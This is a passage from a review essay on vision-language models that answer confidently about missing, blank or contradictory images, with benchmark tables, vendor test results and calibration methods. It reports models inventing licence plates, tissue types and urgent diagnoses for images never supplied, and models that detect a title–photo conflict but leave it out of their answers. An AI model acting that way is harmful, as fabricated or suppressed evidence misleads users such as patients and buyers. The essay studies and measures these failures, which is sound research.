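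But the objection can't explain the models that follow the photograph. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose the image's answer in 71% of the CLASH cases, and relying even more on the image wouldn't make it mention the conflicting caption. The objection therefore applies to models that follow the text without reporting the conflict, and perhaps to the part of a blended answer that comes from the text. A good test would be to train one model against ordinary hallucination and see whether it reports more contradictions, then train another to report contradictions and see whether it invents fewer objects. If each kind of training helped only with its own problem, that would suggest the two abilities are separate.

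The objection is partly right, because text alone can lead a model to describe a picture confidently and in detail. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which the model was given no picture.

### Answers about images that nobody supplied

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images they hadn't attached. Their test, Phantom-0, has 200 questions in 20 categories, including X-rays, birds, paintings, licence plates and circuit diagrams. A typical question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". They didn't tell the models that the images were missing, and a sensible reply would have pointed this out.

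The researchers call an answer a mirage if it describes the missing image without any sign of doubt. GPT-5 judged the answers, including its own, and didn't count any that mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The models included GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On average, they produced mirages more than 60% of the time.

The answers are specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 reported kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reported heart muscle, each with anatomical details that fit its answer. When three models were asked to identify an object in the sky, one answered Mars, another Saturn and the third the Moon.

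Mirage rates depended heavily on the prompt. Asadi and colleagues added an instruction that is common in evaluations, telling the model to base its statements "on the visual evidence in the data". Most models' mirage rates then rose to between 90% and 100%, even though there was no visual evidence.

Adding the line "Number of attachments: 1" also raised the rates sharply. The companies' consumer apps had pointed out the missing image more often than the same models did through developer interfaces, but with the added line the apps did about as badly. This variant is less fair to the models because the prompt contains a false statement about the input. It is still realistic, since software could add such a line automatically even when an upload has failed.

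The researchers used a similar line when they asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without providing the images. "Normal" and replies without a diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them. Many of these diseases were urgent, such as a major heart attack or melanoma. The prompt asked for a final diagnosis in a fixed format, which probably made the model less likely to decline. Even so, a patient whose photograph failed to upload could receive a cancer diagnosis based only on the question.

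### Benchmark scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues then removed the images from six established benchmarks and tested four models. They divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with images to get what they call the mirage score. Average scores were 70% to 80% across the models and 60% to 99% across the benchmarks, with medical benchmarks towards the top.

These scores show how much of a benchmark's score a model can earn from the text alone. They don't show how willing a model is to answer without an image, because the prompts for most of the benchmarks required it to select exactly one option and gave it no way to decline. The table gives the results for three of the models on three benchmarks. The accuracy without images is calculated from the researchers' published counts of correct answers.

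| Benchmark | Model | With images (%) | Without images (%) | With images, after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | GPT-5.1 | 61.5 | 43.8 | 15.4 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5 | 44.9 | 22.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8 | 32.1 | 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | GPT-5.1 | 65.5 | 43.9 | 41.1 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9 | 49.2 | 39.1 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8 | 37.9 | 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | GPT-5.1 | 76.0 | 47.9 | 67.1 |
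| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0 | 49.6 | 68.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0 | 44.6 | 72.8 |

The mirage score doesn't correct for lucky guesses, so it makes the problem look worse than it is. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MicroVQA without images is 71% of its accuracy with them, but this figure falls to 57% after subtracting the 20 points that guessing among five options would earn from both accuracies. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options, the same correction lowers the figure from 63% to 45%. One of the medical benchmarks has only yes-or-no questions, so guessing helps even more there.

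Asadi and colleagues also write that in every case, accuracy without images was greater than the improvement from adding them. Their counts for Gemini 3 Pro don't match this, though they may come from a separate run. Adding images raised its accuracy by 37 points on MicroVQA and 40 on MedXpertQA-MM, more than it scored without them. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest accuracy without images on all three benchmarks and the highest with them, so its lead over the other two models can't come from better use of the text.

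In a further experiment, the researchers took a small language model that can't process images and trained it on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On a held-out test from the same benchmark, it outperformed the large VLMs and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The result shows how much information a benchmark's text can contain, so a high score on such a test is poor evidence that a model used the image. It shows less about the VLMs, which hadn't had the same training.

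Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did better without the warning in 23 subjects and worse in five. They infer that a model that behaves as though it has an image draws on patterns it doesn't use when it is told to guess. That is possible, but the prompt with the warning also asked the model to write out its reason for the answer, so the two prompts differ in more than the warning.

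To make benchmarks fairer, the researchers propose removing every question that at least one of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions and produced the scores in the last column of the table. However, it removes good questions along with bad ones. If three models guess independently among five options, at least one will be right on 49% of the questions, even if the text gives no clues. The MicroVQA results are still notable because all three models scored about as well as random guessing on the remaining questions, although they now had the images.

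### A missing image and a contradictory one

Asadi and colleagues distinguish mirages from hallucinations by what they call a false epistemic frame, meaning a wrong basic assumption about the available evidence. In an ordinary hallucination, the model has a picture and adds or changes a detail, whereas in a mirage it responds as if it had a picture when there is none. Every detail may then follow sensibly from the assumption that there is a picture, and the final answer may even be correct.

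A VLM that receives the shoe listing has a real photograph and a real title, and may read both correctly. Its mistake is to assume that they describe the same shoe. This is harder to detect than a missing photograph, because ordinary software can stop a request that has no attachment but can't tell that a photograph shows the wrong kind of shoe.

This difference also matters for testing. Asadi and colleagues recommend removing the image and checking whether the answer changes. This works for mirages, where the image contributes nothing. But if a model described the shoe as "a red leather Oxford", it would probably drop the word "red" without the photograph. The test would correctly show that the model had used the image but miss that it had accepted the contradiction.

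The boundary is less clear when an image is present but wrong. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) extends the term mirage to answers about blank or unrelated images. A blank image is much like a missing one, but a question about one chest X-ray paired with a different chest X-ray is closer to a contradiction, like a listing with the wrong photograph. The researchers trained ten models to decline in such cases, and the share of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Mirages from blank images disappeared, and the remaining errors came from wrong images of the right general kind. The trained models also declined some questions about valid images.

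*Mirage Probes* (2026) extends the term to cases where the right image is present but the model answers much as it would without one. The researchers try to detect these cases from the model's activations. An answer that follows the title and ignores the photograph could fit this definition, but a blended answer doesn't, since it depends on both.

Mirages and text-driven errors may still have a common cause. In training, a model receives an image and a question and has to produce the right answer. Asadi and colleagues hypothesize that if the model can often answer from the question alone, it can learn to ignore the image. They didn't test this. It would explain why a model gives a title too much weight, but not why a model that has used both the title and the photograph fails to mention that they contradict each other.

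### OpenAI's missing-image tests

OpenAI ran a similar test on its own models by removing all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about scientific charts. The first results are in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's safety tests. A classifier counted 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes the deceptive responses as confident answers about images that weren't there.

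The improvement followed training aimed at this problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 tasks it couldn't complete, including questions with important content removed, and rewarded it for reporting this. The 9% therefore measures how well the training worked on material similar to its target, while Phantom-0 covers a much wider range of pictures. On AbstentionBench, a broader set of unanswerable or badly posed questions, GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have, only slightly more than o3's 44%.

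The gain didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports the same kind of test for the next two versions, but now separates prompts with strict output rules from more lenient ones.

| Model (with reasoning) | Strict output rules (%) | Lenient output rules (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34.3 | 34.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8 | 54.0 |

A model that obeys a strict rule such as "Only output an integer" can't say that the chart is missing. OpenAI explains that GPT-5.2 put following the instruction ahead of declining to answer. That priority accounts for much of the increase but not all of it, because GPT-5.2 also did worse than GPT-5.1 under lenient rules. GPT-5.1's rate was the same under strict and lenient rules, so a strict format doesn't force every model to make up an answer. The comparison with the original GPT-5 is looser, since the update describes the test as measuring whether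 the model attempts an answer at all.

OpenAI's later reports, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), don't include a missing-image rate in their sections on hallucination and deception. The closest result for GPT-6 Astra comes from tasks that need a web search when the search tool is unavailable. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to acknowledge the problem ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. That is encouraging, but the same model family once did well on missing images and then got worse.

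Anthropic runs a test with prompts that refer to missing context, such as an absent attachment. *Anthropic Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, fewer hallucinations* (2026) reports scores of 91.8% for Opus 4.7 and 93.8% for Claude Mythos. Higher scores are better, so the failure rates are about 8% and 6%, although the article at one point calls the scores hallucination rates. These results aren't comparable with OpenAI's figures, because the prompts differ and the missing material isn't always an image.

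### Does grading reward silence about conflicts?

Kalai and colleagues (2025) offer a general explanation for confident wrong answers. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either an error or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a score but never lower it. Developers who select and train models for high scores therefore end up with models that guess.

Suppose a model has a probability *p* of being right, and a wrong answer costs *k* points. The expected score for answering is

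$$p - k(1-p)$$

while "I don't know" scores zero. Without a penalty (*k* = 0), even an answer with a 10% chance of being right is worth 0.1 points, so the model should always answer. If an error costs one point, answering pays only when *p* is above one half. If it costs three points, *p* has to be above three quarters.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the argument with two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI reports that GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini declined 1%, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. o4-mini therefore ranks first on accuracy. If each error loses a point, however, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per error would put GPT-5-thinking-mini first.

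The usual scoring rules can be even less helpful when inputs conflict. If a test treats the image as the truth, a model that detects with certainty that the title contradicts the photograph still earns a point for answering "a running shoe" and nothing for answering "these don't match." Penalizing wrong answers wouldn't change this, because the test counts "a running shoe" as correct.

A fairer test would mix consistent and contradictory listings. Suppose it gives one point for answering a question about a consistent listing correctly and one point for reporting a real conflict, nothing for a false alarm, and −*k* for answering without mentioning a conflict. Let *q* be the probability, given what the model has seen, that the listing is contradictory. Reporting a conflict has an expected score of *q*. Answering scores (1 − *q*) − *kq*, if the model always gets the consistent listings right.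 Reporting is therefore the better choice when

$$q > \frac{1}{2+k}$$

The model should report a conflict when its probability is above 50% if there is no penalty for missed conflicts, and above 10% if the penalty is eight points. A marketplace could set the penalty, *k*, according to how much more a missed fraud costs than a false alarm. Training a model only on the score from CLASH's main test, which has no consistent pairs, would teach it to raise false alarms.

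So the argument extends to conflicts, but it explains only part of the problem. It can explain why a model that detects a contradiction leaves it out of its answer, as GPT-4o often did when Yan and colleagues compared its reasoning with its final answers. It is less useful for explaining a model that never compares the picture with the title. That model isn't suppressing any doubt, so changing how answers are scored will help only if training also teaches it to make the comparison. OpenAI's results with missing images suggest that rewards can change behaviour a great deal, although o3 and GPT-5 differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole improvement to rewards.

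A model that reports a conflict also gives up less than one that says "I don't know", because it can still answer the question correctly: "The photograph shows a running shoe, although the title says Oxford." A grader looking for "running shoe" would accept this. The model is penalized for reporting the conflict when the test, or a marketplace's own software, allows only a single letter or a yes or no.

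## Why confidence stays high when the answer is wrong

CrossCheck-Bench warned of confident affirmation but did not measure confidence. Other researchers have measured it, mostly on ordinary questions about images. They repeatedly found that a model's confidence changes little when its accuracy falls, whether because the questions get harder or because the image is degraded or removed.

### Stated confidence on easier and harder questions

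In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) told ten VLMs to reason through each question, answer it and give a confidence between 0% and 100%. The table shows six of the models on MMMU-Pro, which covers academic subjects, and MathVision, which has harder problems from mathematics competitions. The last two columns give the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest average confidence compatible with the two figures. It equals the true average if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

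| Model | MMMU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMMU-Pro ECE | MathVision accuracy (%) | MathVision ECE | Highest possible confidence, MMMU-Pro (%) | Highest possible confidence, MathVision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73.7 | 0.047 | 56.0 | 0.111 | 78 | 67 |
| o4-mini | 68.7 | 0.174 | 52.4 | 0.327 | 86 | 85 |
| o1 | 70.4 | 0.245 | 51.0 | 0.447 | 95 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.0 | 0.321 | 43.0 | 0.535 | 97 | 97 |
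| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 53.8 | 0.392 | 40.8 | 0.580 | 93 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 38.7 | 0.496 | 24.9 | 0.660 | 88 | 91 |

GPT-4.1's accuracy was 22 points lower on MathVision than on MMMU-Pro, yet its average confidence probably stayed near its upper limit of about 97%. Xuan and colleagues' plots for MathVision show that most models were overconfident across a wide range of confidence levels, so their true average confidence should be close to the upper limits. Only o3 clearly became less confident on the harder problems. Its average confidence must have been between 69% and 78% on MMMU-Pro, and between 45% and 67% on MathVision.

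Xuan and colleagues attribute the better results of o3 and o4-mini to training that lets them use the image itself as they reason. That may be right, but OpenAI has published little about how it trained them, so outsiders can't separate the effect of this ability from the effects of other changes. On MathVision, o4-mini was still badly overconfident.

The results for a third benchmark, MathVista, are less reliable. All ten models scored between 42.6% and 50.0% on it, a strangely narrow range for models that differ so much elsewhere. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 45.5%, but *Linking Perception, Confidence and Accuracy in MLLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 64.7% for the same model. If Xuan and colleagues' scoring marked some right answers as wrong, their ECEs for MathVista are too high.

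They also gave models the same problems once as an image and once as text. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-VL-72B had an expected calibration error of 0.353 with images and 0.008 with text. The text versions were easy, so a model that always reports nearly 100% confidence will look well calibrated on them. With images, the model got 60% of the mathematics questions and 24% of the questions about games right, and its scores imply an average confidence of at most about 96% on each. A marketplace therefore can't assume that a model will report lower confidence in what it reads from a photograph than in what it reads from a title, even when it reads photographs much less reliably.

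Newer models can be overconfident too. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) tested whether four VLMs could tell real legal evidence from synthetic. The models' average confidence was between 6.4 and 6.8, compared with 5.18 for people on the same scale. GPT-5.1 was right 65% of the time at confidence level 5 but only 29% at level 7, where most of its answers were. Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 66% to 21%, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 72% to 55%. More confident answers were therefore less likely to be right, although judging whether an image is fake is a specialised task on which models may have unusual biases.

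### Token confidence and stated confidence compared

A model's stated confidence is generated text, so it doesn't have to match the probability the model gave to its chosen option (its token confidence). Dang and colleagues compared the two on multiple-choice questions. The table gives some of their results, with token confidence first in each pair.

| Model | Benchmark | ECE, token / stated | AUROC, token / stated |
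|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | MMBench | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.91 / 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | MMStar | 0.28 / 0.22 | 0.74 / 0.59 |
| GPT-4o mini | MMBench | 0.13 / 0.08 | 0.89 / 0.78 |
| GPT-4o mini | MMStar | 0.44 / 0.19 | 0.66 / 0.62 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMBench | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.89 / 0.73 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | MMMU-Pro | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMBench | 0.04 / 0.38 | 0.90 / 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMMU-Pro | 0.36 / 0.48 | 0.57 / 0.72 |

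Whether token confidence or stated confidence is better depends on the test, the model and the measure. On MMBench and MMStar, two general tests, token confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably for all four models. On MMMU-Pro, which is much harder, stated confidence ranks them more reliably for the two open models. In both GPT-4o rows, stated confidence has a lower ECE and a lower AUROC than token confidence, so its average level is closer to the model's accuracy but it ranks answers less reliably.

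Overconfidence can't be the main reason that Qwen2.5-VL-7B's stated confidence has an ECE of 0.38 on MMBench, although Dang and colleagues present the figure as severe overconfidence. Their other scores imply that the model got about 88% of the questions right. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so overconfidence can contribute at most 0.12 to the ECE, and the rest must come from confidence that was too low. The low values probably come from Dang and colleagues' practice of entering 50 when the model's confidence was missing. A model that was right 88% of the time and never stated its confidence would get an ECE of exactly 0.38.

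GPT-4o's results on AI2D, a set of questions about diagrams, look doubtful for a similar reason. Its token ECE there is 0.55, which the researchers attribute to the task's difficulty. But the published scores imply that it got only about 21% of the questions right, compared with 82% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An error in matching answer labels would explain this gap better than difficulty does.

Even so, some of the confident errors are real. When Dang and colleagues sorted GPT-4o's MMMU-Pro answers by stated confidence, about 81% of the most confident answers were wrong, compared with roughly 67% of all its answers. The most confident group may have been small, but its answers were not more accurate than the rest.

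They also trained a simple formula to combine the two kinds of confidence, the agreement between them, and two measures of how clearly the model favoured one option. On MMMU-Pro, this cut the ECE for InternVL3.5-8B to 0.02, from 0.42 with stated confidence alone, so the combined score closely matched the model's accuracy on average. But the AUROC fell from 0.70 to 0.60, which means the score was worse at picking out errors.

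Training on human preferences may be one reason confidence is unreliable. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on language models in which token probabilities were reasonably well calibrated after initial training but less so after preference training. That research used only text, so it can't explain why confidence responds so weakly to images.

### When the image is damaged or missing

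Du and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the parts of images that held the relevant evidence. Accuracy fell sharply, but average confidence stayed almost level. If the models' confidence depended on what they could make out in the images, it should have fallen too.

They give exact figures for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MathVision, using a form of token confidence that looks at the *k* most likely tokens at each of the *T* positions in the answer:

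$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_{t,(i)}\right)$$

Here *p* is the probability of the *i*-th most likely token at position *t*. If one token has nearly all the probability, the others have very little, and their logarithms push the score up. With *k* = 2, probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give a score of 2.3, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.7. (Du and colleagues write that lower values mean more certainty, but their formula and their training reward both work the other way round.)

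The score fell by 0.32 when the researchers added noise and by 0.24 when they covered part of the image. It rose by 0.09 when they changed the viewpoint and by 0.11 when they turned the image into a mosaic. These changes aren't percentages, because the score has no fixed maximum. Accuracy on MathVision couldn't fall far, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 23% of the questions right with undamaged images. The researchers don't report its accuracy for each kind of damage.

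Du and colleagues then trained the model on pairs of clean and noisy images, rewarding it for being more confident about the clean one. After training, damage lowered the score by 0.86 to 1.39. The ECE on undamaged images fell only from 0.646 to 0.622, and the increase in accuracy from 23.0% to 26.4% is large enough to account for that drop. The model became more sensitive to damaged images but stayed about as overconfident as before.

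In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on 4,500 questions about images, then again with each image replaced by a detailed description that the same model had written. Accuracy fell from 88.3% to 72.3%, and the ECE rose from 0.088 to 0.254. Adding accuracy and ECE again gives an upper limit for average token confidence of 97% with the images and 98% with the descriptions. The ECE apparently rose because the model made more mistakes without becoming less confident.

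Lost information doesn't fully explain the result, although the description must have left out some details. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, to turn each description into a new picture, then gave LLaVA that picture instead of the text. Accuracy recovered to 84.4% and the ECE fell to 0.149. The generator had no access to the original image, but it fills in likely details, some of which will happen to be right. Kim and colleagues conclude that LLaVA needs some visual input to work properly, even when the text contains much of the same information.

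The effect may be largely a weakness of an old model. On general-knowledge and science questions without images, LLaVA-1.5-7B got 39.8% right with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.42, while Vicuna, the language model it was built from, got 53.9% right with an ECE of 0.20. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B was much closer to its own language model. It got 81.0% right with an ECE of 0.08, while the language model got 83.4% right with an ECE of 0.03.

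For LLaVA, Kim and colleagues built a small module that reads the question and produces vectors to use in place of an image's. The module cut the ECE on the text-only questions from 0.42 to 0.04 and raised accuracy to 62.2%. They describe the vectors as imagined visual information, but part of the gain probably comes from training the module on 2,000 questions of the same kind. On a set of science questions that do have images, LLaVA scored 56.8% with the module and no images, and 54.5% with the real images. If the module only imagined the missing image, it shouldn't do better than the real one. Blank images and random vectors didn't produce the same gains, but these substitutes weren't trained.

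### VL-Calibration: separate scores for seeing and reasoning

A single confidence score doesn't distinguish between doubt about what the image shows and doubt about what follows from it. Xiao, Xu and Gan (2026), in *VL-Calibration*, trained models to report the two separately. The model first describes what it sees, then writes out its reasoning and gives an answer. It rates the description and the reasoning from 0 to 10, and the program divides both ratings by 10 and takes their harmonic mean:

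$$\Phi = \frac{2\,c_{\text{vis}}\,c_{\text{reas}}}{c_{\text{vis}} + c_{\text{reas}}}$$

Suppose a model is given a very dark photograph of a shoe. It rates its description 2 out of 10 and its reasoning 9 out of 10. The harmonic mean is 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 / 1.1, or about 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.55. The lower score has more influence on the harmonic mean, so good reasoning can't make up for a doubtful description.

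The models learn to give these scores through reinforcement learning. They answer each training question eight times, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely. Apart from some refinements, the reward is

$$R = y - 2(\Phi - y)^2 - 0.4(c_{\text{vis}} - s)^2$$

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *s* is an estimate of how reliable the description is. A wrong answer with an overall confidence of 0.33 loses about 0.2 points through the second term, and one with a confidence of 0.9 loses 1.6. The model does best on this term when its confidence equals its actual chance of being right.

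Xiao and colleagues had no labels showing which descriptions were correct, so they had to estimate *s* from the model's own probabilities. They hid 80% of the image and measured how much the probabilities of the words in the description changed. If they hardly changed, the model was probably not relying on the picture. They also measured the entropy of the probabilities, which is low when the model strongly favours particular words. The raw estimate is

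$$S = \log D_{\text{KL}} - \log H$$

where *D* is the change caused by hiding the image and *H* is the entropy. A description scores highly if it depends on the image and the model has little doubt about its wording. The program then converts *S* to a value between 0 and 1 by comparing it with the other descriptions in the same training batch.

The estimate is a rough guide. It separated correct from incorrect descriptions with an AUROC of 0.75 when Gemini 3 Pro judged 1,500 of them. Because the estimate compares descriptions with one another, about half get a target below 0.5 even if nearly all are accurate.

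Averaged over 13 benchmarks, the method improved every measure for Qwen3-VL:

| Model | Accuracy, before / after (%) | ECE, before / after | AUROC, before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 51.6 / 72.7 | 0.421 / 0.098 | 0.52 / 0.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.0 / 76.1 | 0.401 / 0.071 | 0.55 / 0.76 |

The paper's text gives the 8B model's original ECE as 0.204, but its detailed results give 0.401. Much of the drop in ECE comes from more accurate answers. If an overconfident model becomes 21 points more accurate, as the 4B model did, its ECE falls by about 0.21 even if its reported confidence stays the same.

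Splitting the score in two made almost no difference by itself. With the 4B model, an existing method that trains a single score on the same data had an ECE of 0.167, and giving it two scores lowered that only to 0.164. Adding the estimate of visual reliability lowered the ECE to 0.121. Also penalising uncertain words in the description more heavily when the answer is wrong lowered it to 0.098.

The most convincing evidence for the visual part comes from removing the images from DynaMath, a set of math problems, while keeping the text. The original 4B model's average confidence fell from 0.93 to 0.70, so it remained fairly confident about problems whose figures were missing. With single-score training, average confidence fell from 0.94 to 0.53, and with VL-Calibration it fell from 0.83 to 0.22.

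Xiao and colleagues also reviewed 1,000 answers by hand and found that visual hallucination was the main source of confident errors, followed by flawed reasoning and then by the model relying on background assumptions over the picture. The finding is plausible, but they counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, so these errors include many answers that most people would call unsure. The errors also seem to come from the trained model, and an ordinary VLM might make a different mix of mistakes.

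Neither score measures whether the image and the text agree. A model could describe the running shoe correctly, reason correctly from the title "Men's Leather Oxford Dress Shoes", and still blend the two into a shoe that doesn't exist. If it gave itself 9 out of 10 for both the description and the reasoning, its overall score would be 0.9.

### Whether confidence depends on the reasoning

A model can learn to report the right level of confidence without checking its own work. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* tests this on Qwen3-VL and on versions of it trained with VL-Calibration, and concludes that stated confidence is largely independent of the description and reasoning that come before it. Some of its experiments support this conclusion more strongly than others.

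The researchers first swapped parts of the model's output. Another model wrote five alternative descriptions of each image and five alternative lines of reasoning, and the researchers also swapped in other answers. They then compared the probabilities that the model gave to each confidence score from 0 to 10. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical sets of probabilities and 1 for sets with no overlap, and treated anything up to 0.1 as similar. The table shows how often two versions led to similar probabilities on four mathematics benchmarks.

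| Part swapped | Qwen3-VL-4B (%) | After VL-Calibration (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the image | about 40 | 82–90 |
| Reasoning | 18–23 | 34–48 |
| Answer | 58–72 | 78–89 |

These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The instructions required descriptions consistent with the image and reasoning that reached the same answer. Two accurate descriptions of one picture should produce the same confidence, so the high figures for descriptions could be a good sign. The answer swaps are more worrying, because two different answers can't normally both be right. But if both are wrong, low confidence in each would be correct.

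Next, the researchers hid a growing share of the model's description and reasoning from the step that produces the confidence score, leaving the question, image and answer visible. Average confidence fell modestly as they hid up to 75% of the text, then rose when they hid all of it. They call this paradoxical. A simple explanation is that text missing three quarters of its words looks like bad reasoning, while an answer with no reasoning can still look plausible.

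With everything hidden, the original models' confidence was 4 points below normal for the 4B version and 8 points below for the 8B version. Only the VL-Calibration versions were more confident without their reasoning than with it, by 1 to 2 points, and for the 4B version the difference could easily be due to chance.

The third experiment tested whether confidence changed after the model expressed doubt with phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck". These phrases appeared in 22.5% of the 4B model's outputs and 57.2% of its VL-Calibration version's. The researchers cut the text off just before such a phrase and again at the end of the sentence, then measured confidence at both points with the final answer held fixed. Confidence changed by no more than 2 points in 78.5% of cases for the original model and 49.0% for the VL-Calibration version, and it did not fall systematically in either. In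 one example, the model interrupted itself six times, gave a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

A model's confidence shouldn't always fall after it writes "wait", since it may be about to correct a mistake. The word may also be a habit that training has rewarded. But a reader would take six interruptions as a reason for doubt, and the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect any doubt.

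### The Trajectory-Grounding Score

To measure how far confidence depends on the reasoning, the researchers propose the Trajectory-Grounding Score (TGS), where a "trajectory" is everything the model writes from its description to its answer. One version, TGS-self, is the average confidence with the description and reasoning visible minus the average with them hidden:

$$\text{TGS-self} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(\tau) - \mu(\tau_{\text{masked}})\right]$$

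Here τ is the trajectory and μ is the expected confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. In the masking results above, the TGS-self scores for the original 4B and 8B models were 0.043 and 0.079, and they fell to −0.012 and −0.018 after VL-Calibration.

A TGS-self score near zero doesn't prove that a model ignores its reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning raises the model's confidence from 0.7 to 0.9 and flawed reasoning lowers it from 0.7 to 0.5, as they should. If half of the reasoning is flawed, the rises and falls cancel out and TGS-self is zero.

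TGS-pair avoids this problem by comparing a good trajectory with a flawed one. A large model that had the right answer wrote a description and reasoning for each question. The researchers then created flawed versions, each with one change, which was a false detail in the description, an error in the reasoning, or a wrong final answer. The score is the tested model's confidence in the good version minus its confidence in the flawed one, averaged over the three kinds of change and ten benchmarks. There are about 18,300 pairs for each kind of change.

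On a scale of 0 to 1, an error reduced the two original models' confidence by an average of only 0.059 and 0.084. VL-Calibration shrank these reductions to 0.053 and 0.065, although the change for the smaller model is well within the margin of error. False details in the description had the least effect on confidence.

Some of this insensitivity is reasonable. When the researchers changed only the description or the reasoning, they left the correct final answer in place, so high confidence in that answer was still justified. This explanation applies less to VL-Calibration, which rates the description separately and should lower that rating when the description is wrong. The changes were also small, affecting a median of 1.6% of the words in a description. Another VLM identified the flawed description 75.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

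### How low calibration error can hide the problem

A model can get a low ECE by learning how often it is right on each kind of question. Suppose it answers 90 of 100 easy questions correctly and 30 of 100 hard ones. If it reports 90% confidence on every easy question and 30% on every hard one, its ECE is zero and its AUROC is 0.81, higher than the average for VL-Calibration. Yet its confidence depends only on how hard the question is, so it would stay the same even if the model's reasoning were nonsense.

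A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) and still miss contradictions, especially when contradictory listings are rare. If 95 of 100 listings are consistent, a model that always answers "yes, they match" with 95% confidence has an ECE of zero but misses all five contradictions.

Senoglu and colleagues found a related effect, which they call confidence compression, on OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about medical images. An existing method called SteerConf gave MedGemma-4B an ECE of only 0.05 by keeping most confidence scores close to the model's average accuracy, and its AUROC was 0.69. The researchers' own training method had a worse ECE, 0.18, but a better AUROC, 0.93, so choosing by ECE alone would favor the method that was worse at finding errors.

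Senoglu and colleagues' method makes confidence depend more directly on the evidence. They showed the model each question with either the real image or a black one, and with either the original wrong options or replacements, and had it answer ten times under each of the four conditions. If replacing the image with a black one lowered accuracy from 80% to 30%, training pushed confidence down by the same 50 points. A marketplace could apply the same idea to conflicts by training on matching and mismatched titles, but they didn't test this.

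On MedXpertQA, the hardest medical test, training reduced MedGemma's calibration error (ECE) from 0.66 to 0.18, but its AUROC was only 0.51, so its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones barely better than chance. The training had made the model less confident overall without making its confidence more informative about individual answers.

Calibration can also fail to carry over to new kinds of questions. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* reports results on GQA, which has questions about everyday scenes, and MM-Vet, a mixed set of visual tasks. VL-Calibration raised the 4B model's ECE from 0.20 to 0.22 on GQA and from 0.32 to 0.35 on MM-Vet. It lowered the 8B model's ECE, but only to 0.25 on GQA and 0.34 on MM-Vet, well above the 0.07 that Xiao and colleagues report for their own benchmarks. Those benchmarks lean heavily towards mathematics, so a low ECE on them is weak evidence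 of good calibration on product photographs.

### What this implies for conflicting inputs

None of these studies compared a model's confidence when the image and text match with its confidence when they contradict each other. The evidence that models confidently accept contradictions is therefore mostly indirect. Confidence stays high when questions are hard and when images are damaged or missing, so it may well stay high when the image and text conflict.

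In the closest test, a false detail was added to the description so that it contradicted the image, and the model's confidence hardly fell. But the model treats that description as its own earlier output, and may handle a seller's title differently. Among the experiments described earlier, the closest is the one on Qur'an references, where MiniCPM-V 4.5 marked nearly all its wrong verdicts "high", though the conflict there was with background knowledge.

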